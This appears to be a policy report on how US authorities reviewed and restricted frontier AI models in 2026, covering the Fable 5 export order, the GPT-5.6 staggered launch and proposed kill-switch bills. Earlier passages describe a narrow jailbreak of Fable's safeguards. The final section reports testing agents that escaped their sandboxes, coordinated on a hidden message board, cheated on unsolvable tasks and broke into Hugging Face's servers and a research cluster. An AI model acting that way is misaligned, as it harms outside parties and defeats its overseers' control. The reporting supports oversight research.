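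Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. Once the free credits ran out, Mythos Preview was to cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 for input and $40 for output, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Business customers outside the verification programme can also use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security, a tool that scans code for flaws. This route limits what the model can be used for as well as who can use it, although a dishonest customer could presumably scan open-source code that other people rely on.

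One of the objections from other countries came from India. The first Glasswing group had no Indian members, and the trade body Nasscom reportedly wrote to Anthropic that Indian companies maintain code used worldwide, according to The Tech Portal's *India's Data Ingenious now has access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic included India in its June expansion without naming the recipients. On 21 November, Data Ingenious, a software company in Jaipur, announced that it had access to Mythos 5.2.

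Access may still be of limited use to a foreign government. India's cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, has confined Mythos to small experiments because it does not want to expose sensitive data to a model on someone else's servers. Publishing the weights would let governments run the model on their own servers, but it would also give the model to attackers.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in whom it admits. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* argues that the programme ties major institutions to Anthropic's products as the company prepares to go public. This does not show that Anthropic chose partners for that reason, since a sensible list of critical software makers would include many of its best potential customers. But the overlap is a good reason to have someone else choose the partners, as the Stanford report on foundation models proposed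 in 2021.

In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually be the ideal place for such work. In October it kept control of admissions, though it now reviews applicants for Specialized Access together with the US government. A foreign electricity company that wants to test its own grid with the least restricted version may therefore have to satisfy the US government as well as Anthropic.

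## The US government suspends one launch and delays another, June and July 2026

Before April 2026, the Trump administration's review of new models consisted mainly of voluntary tests at CAISI. Trump had repealed many of President Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office. Then Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could find serious flaws in widely used software, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to an urgent meeting about the model (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order*). Bessent became one of the administration's main supporters of an executive order on reviewing such models.

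The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic. The company had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put it on a national security blacklist.

### The order Trump declined to sign

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand, with some invited executives already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly told him the industry feared that a voluntary review could become a licensing system, slow American developers and give China the lead. SiliconANGLE (2026) cites a Politico report that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also opposed the order and that OpenAI supported it.

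Trump told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and thought it "could have been a blocker", as Insurance Journal's *Trump Postpones Signing AI Security Order Over Parts He Disliked* (2026) reports. He did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

Under a leaked draft of the order, developers could choose whether to take part, and one clause ruled out a mandatory licence. The main burden would have been delay, since the draft asked developers to submit certain models at least 90 days before release. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, noted that companies had recently released six models within three months, so officials could have had several to review at once.

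Days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures from Trump's political movement had pushed in the other direction, urging him to make testing mandatory.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. The main known change was a shorter review period, cut from at least 90 days to at most 30. This addressed the complaint about speed, but it did little for anyone who feared that the review would work as a licence in practice, because the clause against licensing was unchanged. The White House stressed in a social media post that it was not overseeing all new models.

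### What section 3 of the order provides

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave federal agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review. The White House text describes the following process:

1. Agencies develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can hack.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides what level of ability makes a model a "covered frontier model", after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cybersecurity agency.
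3. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing is covered.
4. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days.
5. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners" to receive the model early.

Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a company might learn that its model is covered without learning how close it was to the threshold. The benchmark also concerns only hacking, so a model that was excellent at designing biological weapons but poor at hacking would not be covered.

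Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute broadly welcomed the order but worried about the NSA director's discretion. He told O'Brien that the government could "weaponize" it against companies it was clashing with, such as Anthropic.

Under the order, the 30 days come before developers "plan to release such models to other trusted partners", as DW reported. Many reports misstated when the period ends. O'Brien's article, for example, described a review of up to a month before public release. A developer that gave officials a model on 1 September and used the full 30 days would give it to partners on 1 October. The order sets no length for the partner stage, so the public might get the model a few days later or not for months.

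The licensing clause limits only section 3, because it provides that "this section" does not authorise a mandatory licence. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. The Commerce Department could therefore restrict a model under export law without contradicting the order's wording, and it did so ten days later.

### Fable 5 goes offline

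Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June, alongside Mythos 5, the less restricted version for its Project Glasswing partners. The US government and UK AISI both helped test Fable's safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had also approved the launch, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

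The government then learned of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to prompt Fable into identifying several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. The administration later claimed that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports, citing Politico, that Amodei had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

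At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic would need an individual licence, "until further notice", before giving either model to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers in a suit against the order.

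Americans could legally have kept using both models. But the ban covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The company had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time, and it switched both models off for everyone three days after Fable's release.

The dispute then moved quickly:

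- **14 June:** More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts ask the administration to lift the restrictions.
- **15 June:** Anthropic's technical staff meet officials at the Commerce Department.
- **18 June:** Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives send Lutnick 12 questions about his legal basis and evidence.
- **23 June:** Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, asks a federal court to cancel the order.
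- **26 June:** Lutnick lets Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 approved American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees. Fable 5 stays offline.
- **30 June:** Lutnick withdraws the controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Anthropic makes Fable 5 available again worldwide.

### Whether using a model is an export

American export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or releases it to a foreigner inside the United States, which is called a "deemed export". Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a licence.

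Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers he cited. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia.

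Neither power is likely to cover a chatbot's customers, who send prompts and receive answers but never receive the model's weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department advised companies that providing remote access to cloud software was not an export if they did not hand over the underlying technology or source code. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the bill's sponsors thought the department lacked that power.

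The department's best reply may be that distillation could give a foreign company some of Fable's abilities without the weights. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this unconvincing. An engineer can, with difficulty, reconstruct a program's source code from the finished program, yet the regulations do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The order had a firmer basis where it covered foreign employees who handle the weights.

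Mayer Brown also found no precedent for basing a worldwide restriction on a rule about particular countries' military intelligence. Users in Canada needed a licence, as did users in Russia. But the firm accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for its concern.

The House members asked whether the department had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires. S&P Global (2026) reports that in July Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that "is informed" letters did not need one. No court has decided whether he is right. Legion's lawyers dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the department can use the same legal argument again,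 and the next company would have to challenge it from the beginning.

### How serious the bypass was

Lutnick warned in his letter that foreign military intelligence services might use the models, but he gave no details of the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, said the company had received only verbal evidence of a possible narrow bypass. As Anthropic understood it, the method amounted to asking the model to read particular code and fix the flaws in it.

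Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a fair and transparent process set out in law. It also argued that if every developer had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would stop across the industry. That seems right for current technology, given that UK AISI had bypassed the safeguards of every system it had tested by December 2025.

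Anthropic later tested other models and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable ones, such as GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration of an attack. If these results are right, the bypass added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and covered only the flaws in Amazon's report, so the results do not rule out that someone could have extended the method to harder attacks. Officials had good reason to investigate, because only the safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's full hacking ability. But Anthropic had set Fable's filters to block many harmless requests, so that a user who got past them would usually reach only routine work. It said that Amazon's finding was such a case and that nobody had found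 a universal jailbreak for Fable.

Kessler defended the order as based on the government's evaluation of the risks. When asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If they thought this of the old ones, it is hard to see why the bypass justified a worldwide ban. CAISI had stopped publishing its assessments that month, so outsiders know its view only from the two parties to the dispute.

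The order may have had a second reason. According to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026), officials worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners with close links to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. This could explain why the order also covered Mythos 5, even though Amazon's report was about Fable.

### What Anthropic changed and promised

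Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's method in more than 99% of cases. The company admitted that the classifier would also interrupt harmless coding and debugging more often.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or if "circumstances change". Anthropic described its commitments more specifically. It promised officials earlier access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It also offered staff and computing power for joint research, and promised to tell the government quickly about significant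 jailbreaks.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little work it takes to turn it into a real attack;
- how easily someone else could find it.

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score very low on the first. An agreed scale would have given both sides something more definite to argue about in June, although developers benefit from a scale that makes most jailbreaks look minor. The draft was also meant for companies to use, and it would not oblige the Commerce Department to refrain from acting when a score was low.

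### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 companies first

OpenAI had been showing the government its next model, GPT-5.6, for about a month when officials asked it to limit the launch. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that the request came from the national cyber director's office and the White House science office. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

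OpenAI's results partly support that description. On one test of exploiting software flaws, the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. But OpenAI rated it below the Critical cyber threshold in its safety framework. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, the model found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

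On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly released Mythos 5, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to The Information. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* reports that OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the launch but had not expected officials to approve each customer.

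OpenAI described the arrangement more mildly in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), writing that it had "shared" the partners' participation with the government. But it wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. OpenAI had agreed because this seemed the quickest way to a general release while the administration worked out the details of the executive order.

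CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model publicly. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official's denial: "No such permission is required or granted." OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

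### The two cases compared

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal force | A licence requirement, with criminal and civil penalties | A request, with no stated penalty |
| Timing | Three days after launch; controls lasted 18 days | Before launch; the limited preview lasted 13 days |
| Evidence | A verbal account of one bypass, with no details in the letter | A general concern about capability, with no specific flaw made public |
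| Right of appeal | None in Lutnick's letters; a customer's lawsuit ended without a ruling | No formal decision to appeal |

Suspending Fable after its release did more damage than delaying OpenAI's launch, though both interventions lasted about the same time. Anthropic's customers had begun to rely on Fable and lost it on a Friday evening with no warning, while OpenAI's customers had to wait for a model they had never used. OpenAI might also have staggered its launch anyway, so the government may not have caused the full 13-day delay.

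Both companies faced restrictions even though they had tested their models with the government beforehand. Anthropic had worked with officials on Fable's safeguards before launch, and OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 to them for weeks. The restrictions on OpenAI make it harder to argue that the administration was only punishing a company it disliked, though Anthropic was treated more harshly. The administration could say this was because Anthropic had refused a request first, if Politico's account of Amodei's resistance is accurate.

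Anthropic could apply for a licence, and Lutnick explained how in his first letter. But he published no criteria for granting one, and in his letter of 30 June he did not promise notice or a hearing if he reimposed the controls. OpenAI could in principle have ignored the request and launched, but it would have had to do so while Fable was offline. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the process in the executive order.

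## Whether the US review is a licence, and what delay costs

The White House said on 3 August 2026 that it had finished the review framework required by Executive Order 14409, but would not disclose its contents. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework itself is not. Officials could therefore publish the framework without declassifying anything.

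OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed a draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August the White House previewed the framework with selected technology companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers. More than 25 organisations from the left and right then wrote to the White House asking it to publish the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found it still unpublished on 13 October, and the White House does not appear to have released it since.

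Reporters have learned some of the framework's contents. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* describes a system in which developers can volunteer closed models for review under agreed security terms. The framework also states that nothing in it restricts open models after release. Officials lose little by agreeing to that alone, since nobody can recall published weights. But if they also leave open models alone before release, a company that plans to publish its weights will face less scrutiny than one that keeps them private.

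### The argument that the review is a licence

Think tanks with different politics have called the review a licence. On 26 June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) said the executive order set up a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published in August by the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reached the same conclusion. The argument is that the government asked developers to wait, that a developer who refused could expect a penalty, and that the public got the models only after officials agreed.

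There is good evidence that the government asked both OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back their models. When OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies, Sam Altman wrote that it was doing so "at the request of the US government" and had planned an open launch, which makes it less likely that OpenAI would have staggered the release anyway. An official told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes the same official saying that the model had to stay locked down until the government's national security systems were hardened, which might take a few weeks. If that was the aim, the export order was a way to impose a delay that Anthropic had declined.

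The evidence of a penalty is also strong, though it comes from one case. Anthropic reportedly resisted a request and then received an order backed by criminal and civil penalties. The Center for American Progress calls this an implicit threat to every later model. Two weeks after the order, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6. Outsiders cannot know how much Anthropic's case influenced OpenAI's decision, but careful lawyers would have considered it.

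Whether officials gave permission before each release is more disputed. The commerce secretary clearly had to lift his own order before Anthropic could restore Fable 5 to everyone. For GPT-5.6, Axios' source described a green light shortly before the public launch, but a White House official denied that any permission was "required or granted". Both accounts could be accurate in a narrow sense, because officials may have told OpenAI that they had no further concerns. That statement would have no legal effect, but a nervous company would wait for it before launching.

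### The objections

The order's text includes a disclaimer of any mandatory licence, but the Commerce Department still used export law against Anthropic. The White House also said in June that it was not overseeing all new models. That could be true even if a few of them needed a licence, since licensing systems normally cover only the products a government considers risky.

A better objection is that Congress has passed no law requiring a licence. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, written just after Trump signed the order, predicted that courts would immediately stop a permit system with no plausible basis in statute. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department claimed a basis in export law. Lawyers have questioned that claim, but the one lawsuit ended without a ruling. The lack of a licensing law makes the system easier to challenge, but refusal is still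 risky. A threat can work even if a court would eventually reject it, because a model may lose much of its commercial value before the case ends.

The evidence from later models is the hardest to interpret. In September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon. None appears to have faced an export order or a public request to delay general release. Only approved users got Astra's full hacking abilities or early access to Argon, but developers have their own reasons for such limits. OpenAI, for example, was concerned about Astra's skill at hacking.

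This record is consistent with the review having become voluntary in practice, but also with developers now submitting their models early, waiting until officials are satisfied and then launching without a public dispute. A senior official said in September that the policy was for the government to review every new frontier model before partners received it. Outsiders cannot tell how many models went through the review or whether any developer declined, because the framework and its results are secret.

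Transformer's claim that developers now "need the government's permission" to release a frontier model goes further than the evidence. The Fable case showed that the government could remove a model it objected to, which is a power to block rather than a licence. Customer-by-customer approval of GPT-5.6 was much closer to a licence, but it lasted 13 days and involved one company. The claim is strong for June and July but unproven for the period since.

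### What critics want instead

Most of these critics accept that a government should sometimes be able to stop a release. Transformer thinks a licence may be necessary but calls this one the worst version, because officials acted after launch, without an agreed threshold, against a company they were already fighting. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main concern is that officials can use their discretion in secret. In its hypothetical example, they name the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democratic National Committee. It offers no evidence that this has happened.

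Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, who broadly welcomed the order, similarly worried that officials could use the NSA director's discretion to favour one company over another, even if the review never became a licence. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser quoted by PYMNTS, called the approvals an "almost vibes-based system" and blamed the administration for failing to hire the experts it needed.

Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) makes the opposite complaint, that the review is too weak because it is voluntary. It argues that hacking is a good subject for a binding rule because testers can tell fairly objectively whether a model exploited a flaw. A voluntary review cannot bind a reckless developer, a foreign one or one that changes its mind. The Fable order, issued soon afterwards, showed that officials could bind an American company, but they did so without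 using the benchmark that would have made the decision easier to defend.

### What a delay costs

Delay first harms the people who could have used the model. Doc McConnell, a former official at the US civilian cybersecurity agency, said in Federal News Network's *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives* that secret benchmarks and early-access pilots would keep new models from defenders who could use them now. The order does give some defenders early access as trusted partners, so delay mostly harms everyone else, including small security firms and the many companies whose software no partner will check.

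The second drawback of delay is that American developers lose ground to Chinese ones. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned on 30 June that limits on release threatened to slow American innovation and help Chinese rivals sell competing models abroad. The American review has no power over developers in China. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, another former Biden adviser, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models could help Chinese companies. Officials have considered other ways to restrict Chinese models, such as requiring American companies that host them to accept liability for breaches, but these were still under negotiation in August.

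Third, delay may harm competition. Large developers saw the rules in draft, have staff to deal with the agencies and can afford to leave a finished model idle for a month. The Chokepoint State article argues that they may welcome a discretionary system because it lets them share control of the market with the government. It cites the law firm A&O Shearman's advice that companies should engage "proactively" with agencies to become trusted partners. Few small companies build models capable enough to be covered, so they are probably disadvantaged mostly in getting access to other companies' models.

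### Thirty days or ninety

David Sacks, who had reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary review could become a licence, defended the final version of the order. He wrote that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 was "a game changer", because developers could run it alongside their other preparations without delaying a launch. He added that the 30 days were calendar days, and that the review was meant for models with a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, not every minor update.

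Some rough figures show why the difference matters. Suppose that the top place on Epoch AI's general capability index changes hands about every seven weeks, or 49 days:

- A 30-day delay would use up about 60% of a typical lead (30 ÷ 49 ≈ 0.61).
- A 90-day delay would last nearly two leads (90 ÷ 49 ≈ 1.8), so two rivals might overtake the model before anyone could buy it.

These figures assume that one developer waits while its rivals do not. If every leading American developer waited 30 days, each model would arrive a month later but lead its American rivals for as long as before. The developers would still lose ground to foreign rivals. The best open models, many of them Chinese, were about four months behind in early 2026, so a 30-day wait could erase a quarter of that lead and a 90-day wait three-quarters. The loss might be smaller, because a Chinese company that trains on an American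 model's answers also has to wait for that model to be released.

A longer review also leaves officials with more models to review at once. When the 90-day version was under discussion, companies had recently released six models in three months, or about one every 15 days. At that rate, agencies would have had six models under review at any time with a 90-day period and two with a 30-day period. A centre with CAISI's budget would struggle with six, and might rush the tests even though each developer had waited three months.

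Sacks is right that 30 days need not delay a launch, as long as the developer has a nearly finished model a month early and officials raise no objection. But any time with trusted partners is extra, and it delays the launch unless the developer would have spent it that way anyway. OpenAI also had to hold back the general release of GPT-5.6 even though it had been showing the model to the government for about a month, roughly the period in the order.

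### The cost of a failed release

The usual reply is that releasing too early can also waste time. Fable 5 was on sale for three days and then offline for 19. If officials had learned of Amazon's method during a review, Anthropic could have trained its new filter before customers began to rely on the model. De Mooy (2026) notes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that hospitals, banks and universities discovered that the government could cut off a critical supplier without warning. Some may now hesitate to depend on any frontier model, and developers would then lose more than a few weeks of sales.

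The same case also shows the limits of this reply, because the dispute happened even though the government and UK AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before launch. With more time, testers might have found the bypass, or they might have seen it and thought it too minor to report. A review prevents a recall only if officials use it to decide which weaknesses they will tolerate.

Neither side has measured the effects it claims. Critics of delay have not shown how much work users lost while GPT-5.6 was restricted, or whether Chinese developers gained customers from it. Defenders of the review have not shown how many government systems officials repaired during the extra weeks, or whether the repairs stopped any attacks. The defenders' evidence would be easier to provide, since agencies could publish a count of repaired flaws without describing them. For now, the choice of 30 days looks like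 a political compromise, with little evidence that it is better than 15 or 60.

### Free speech and prior restraint

A formal licence could also face a constitutional challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. American courts are especially suspicious of a "prior restraint", which blocks speech before it is published. Whether that doctrine applies to a model depends on which part of the model counts as speech.

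Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train and run a model, because people write, read and discuss them. They think it probably also protects text that people produce with a model, because that text is their own speech, made with a tool. They think it probably does not protect the weights, because these are machine instructions that no human can read as an argument.

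The closest precedent also arose from export rules. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before exporting an encryption program he had written. A district court agreed that the program was speech. According to Mark and Scher, the appeals court distinguished human-readable source code from object code, the version a machine runs, and they consider weights more like object code. The case never reached the Supreme Court and is not binding, so the question remains open.

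If people's use of a chatbot is protected, keeping the chatbot from the public restrains speech even though the weights are not speech. Mark and Scher still expect courts to allow a licensing law. They distinguish a direct ban on publication from an "administrative" restraint, in which an applicant goes through a procedure with legal safeguards. The government can justify a direct ban only by showing a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They also conclude that Congress would have to pass a new law, because courts expect agencies to have clear authority for such important decisions.

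Mark and Scher insist on a statute and proper procedure even though they favour restricting dangerous models. The present review has neither a licensing statute nor a published procedure, so it is more vulnerable to a legal challenge than the law they have in mind. But someone has to bring the case, and a developer that wants the government's goodwill has a strong reason not to.

Some critics worry more about what the government might demand in return for approval. The James Madison Institute argues that when officials stand between a company and its revenue, they can extract concessions on what a model may say, as China's government does. Officials testing a model's hacking ability have no obvious reason to examine its political opinions. But if one raised the subject in a private meeting, the public would probably not find out, and the company might prefer to comply.

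### Proposals for repairing the review

De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable and proposes rules for doing it. She points out that export controls have long used public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while agencies kept their assessment methods secret. For AI, officials could publish the kinds of hacking ability that trigger a review and keep the test questions classified. Developers could then predict, before they finished training a model, whether it would need review.

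Her other main proposals concern what happens once a review begins:

- **Time limit:** If the period runs out, the developer may release the model, unless officials name a legal power that lets them restrict it.
- **Reasons:** Officials choose from a short list of outcomes, such as approval, approval with conditions or a limited delay, and explain the choice in writing.
- **Appeal:** A developer can see the evidence, apart from narrow security redactions, and take its case to a different authority.
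- **Public figures:** The government publishes how many models it reviewed each year, how long it took and what it decided.

Release by default would make the biggest difference, because an official could no longer stop a model by doing nothing. It could also lead cautious officials to restrict a model near the deadline because they had not finished testing it. Requiring them to give reasons would discourage this, provided someone outside the agency reads those reasons.

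The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on the NSA director, who sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors, and having NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. The centres have secure buildings and suitable staff, and take no money from the developers they would assess. They would be less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which contains the NSA, would choose them. The department has also been fighting Anthropic in court, so the arrangement might not reassure the company.

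The Center for American Progress wants Congress to give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, subject to disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. It would apply these safeguards "regardless of the authority used". A new law would achieve little if the Commerce Department could avoid the safeguards by sending another export-control letter.

### The FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act

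Two House bills introduced on 23 July would let officials stop a model in an emergency. A Senate bill would require a kill switch but let companies decide when to use it.

| Bill | Who could stop a model | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary, if a company's actions pose an "imminent catastrophic risk" | In a House committee; one sponsor is rewriting it |
| AI Kill Switch Act | The Department of Homeland Security, in certain emergencies | Introduced in the House |
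| AI Emergency Button Act | The developer | Blocked in the Senate on 16 September when its sponsor tried to speed it through |

The FRONTIER Act would limit state AI laws and set duties for developers based on their size. These duties include risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A new under secretary of commerce could license independent organisations to assess developers, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A company that defied an order to suspend or restrict development could face civil or criminal penalties.

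"Imminent catastrophic risk" is a demanding test. If Anthropic is right that weaker models could reproduce the Fable bypass, the June order would almost certainly have failed that test. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes independent verification and supports the bill, thinks the test may be too demanding and wants officials to be able to make companies fix weaknesses before a catastrophe is imminent. A lower threshold would let officials act on more problems, but it would also restore some of the discretion that critics of the June order dislike.

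The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require developers to maintain a way to suspend or shut down their most advanced systems. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to use it. Such an order would not affect copies of open weights. Rand Paul, who blocked the Senate bill, objected that an open-ended requirement could cover search engines and medical software (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026).

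Neither House bill would create a licence, because developers could release a model without waiting for approval. Both would put an emergency power into a statute written for AI, which would address part of the complaint about the Fable order. The published summaries don't make clear whether either bill would stop the Commerce Department from using export law as it did in June.

Neither bill is likely to pass soon. In September Jay Obernolte, the FRONTIER Act's Republican sponsor, hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI bill could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But Lau and colleagues reported on 1 December that his Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, was still reworking the bill and might go ahead without him. Her version would add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their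 successors. Any unpassed bills will lapse in January, when Democrats take control of the House committee that handles the FRONTIER Act, with Frank Pallone in line to chair it (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*).

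## Incidents in testing extend the rules to training and internal use, July to October 2026

A review before release cannot prevent harm that a model causes while its developer is still training and testing it. Developers let models act during this period, sometimes for days and with weakened safeguards. During such a test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts many open models. OpenAI had never planned to release the model behind most of the attack, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered that model.

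### The break-in at Hugging Face

The models ran as agents, meaning that each worked through a task by itself using software tools. OpenAI put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, and meant to keep it away from the internet and the other agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* give this sequence:

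- **Late May:** An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **4–5 July:** Agents overload a shared software service, and it fails. OpenAI repairs it, but the leaders in charge of the repair do not know about the message board. Testing restarts.
- **8 July:** Agents in a new round of hacking tests set up another message board.
- **11–13 July:** Agents break into Hugging Face, run code on dozens of its servers and obtain a limited amount of private data.
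- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses an attack by an AI agent, without knowing whose agent it was.
- **19–20 July:** An OpenAI security alert leads investigators to the agents, which have by then also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. The next day, the investigators connect them to Hugging Face.
- **21 July:** OpenAI discloses its involvement.

Hugging Face had therefore caught the attack and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

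Two outside groups examined the agents' behaviour: METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched in that round never took part, but those that did could together do things that none could have done alone.

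Many of the agents were working on tasks that could not be solved. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board. The agents had already found a way to produce the expected answers by cheating, but they wrongly assumed that an automated scorer would also check their methods. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. The attack could not have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check their methods.

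OpenAI put more emphasis on attempts to look up solutions online. Both accounts can be true, because agents searched for solutions before they turned to the scorer. But if METR is right about the main motive, hiding the answers better would not have prevented the attack.

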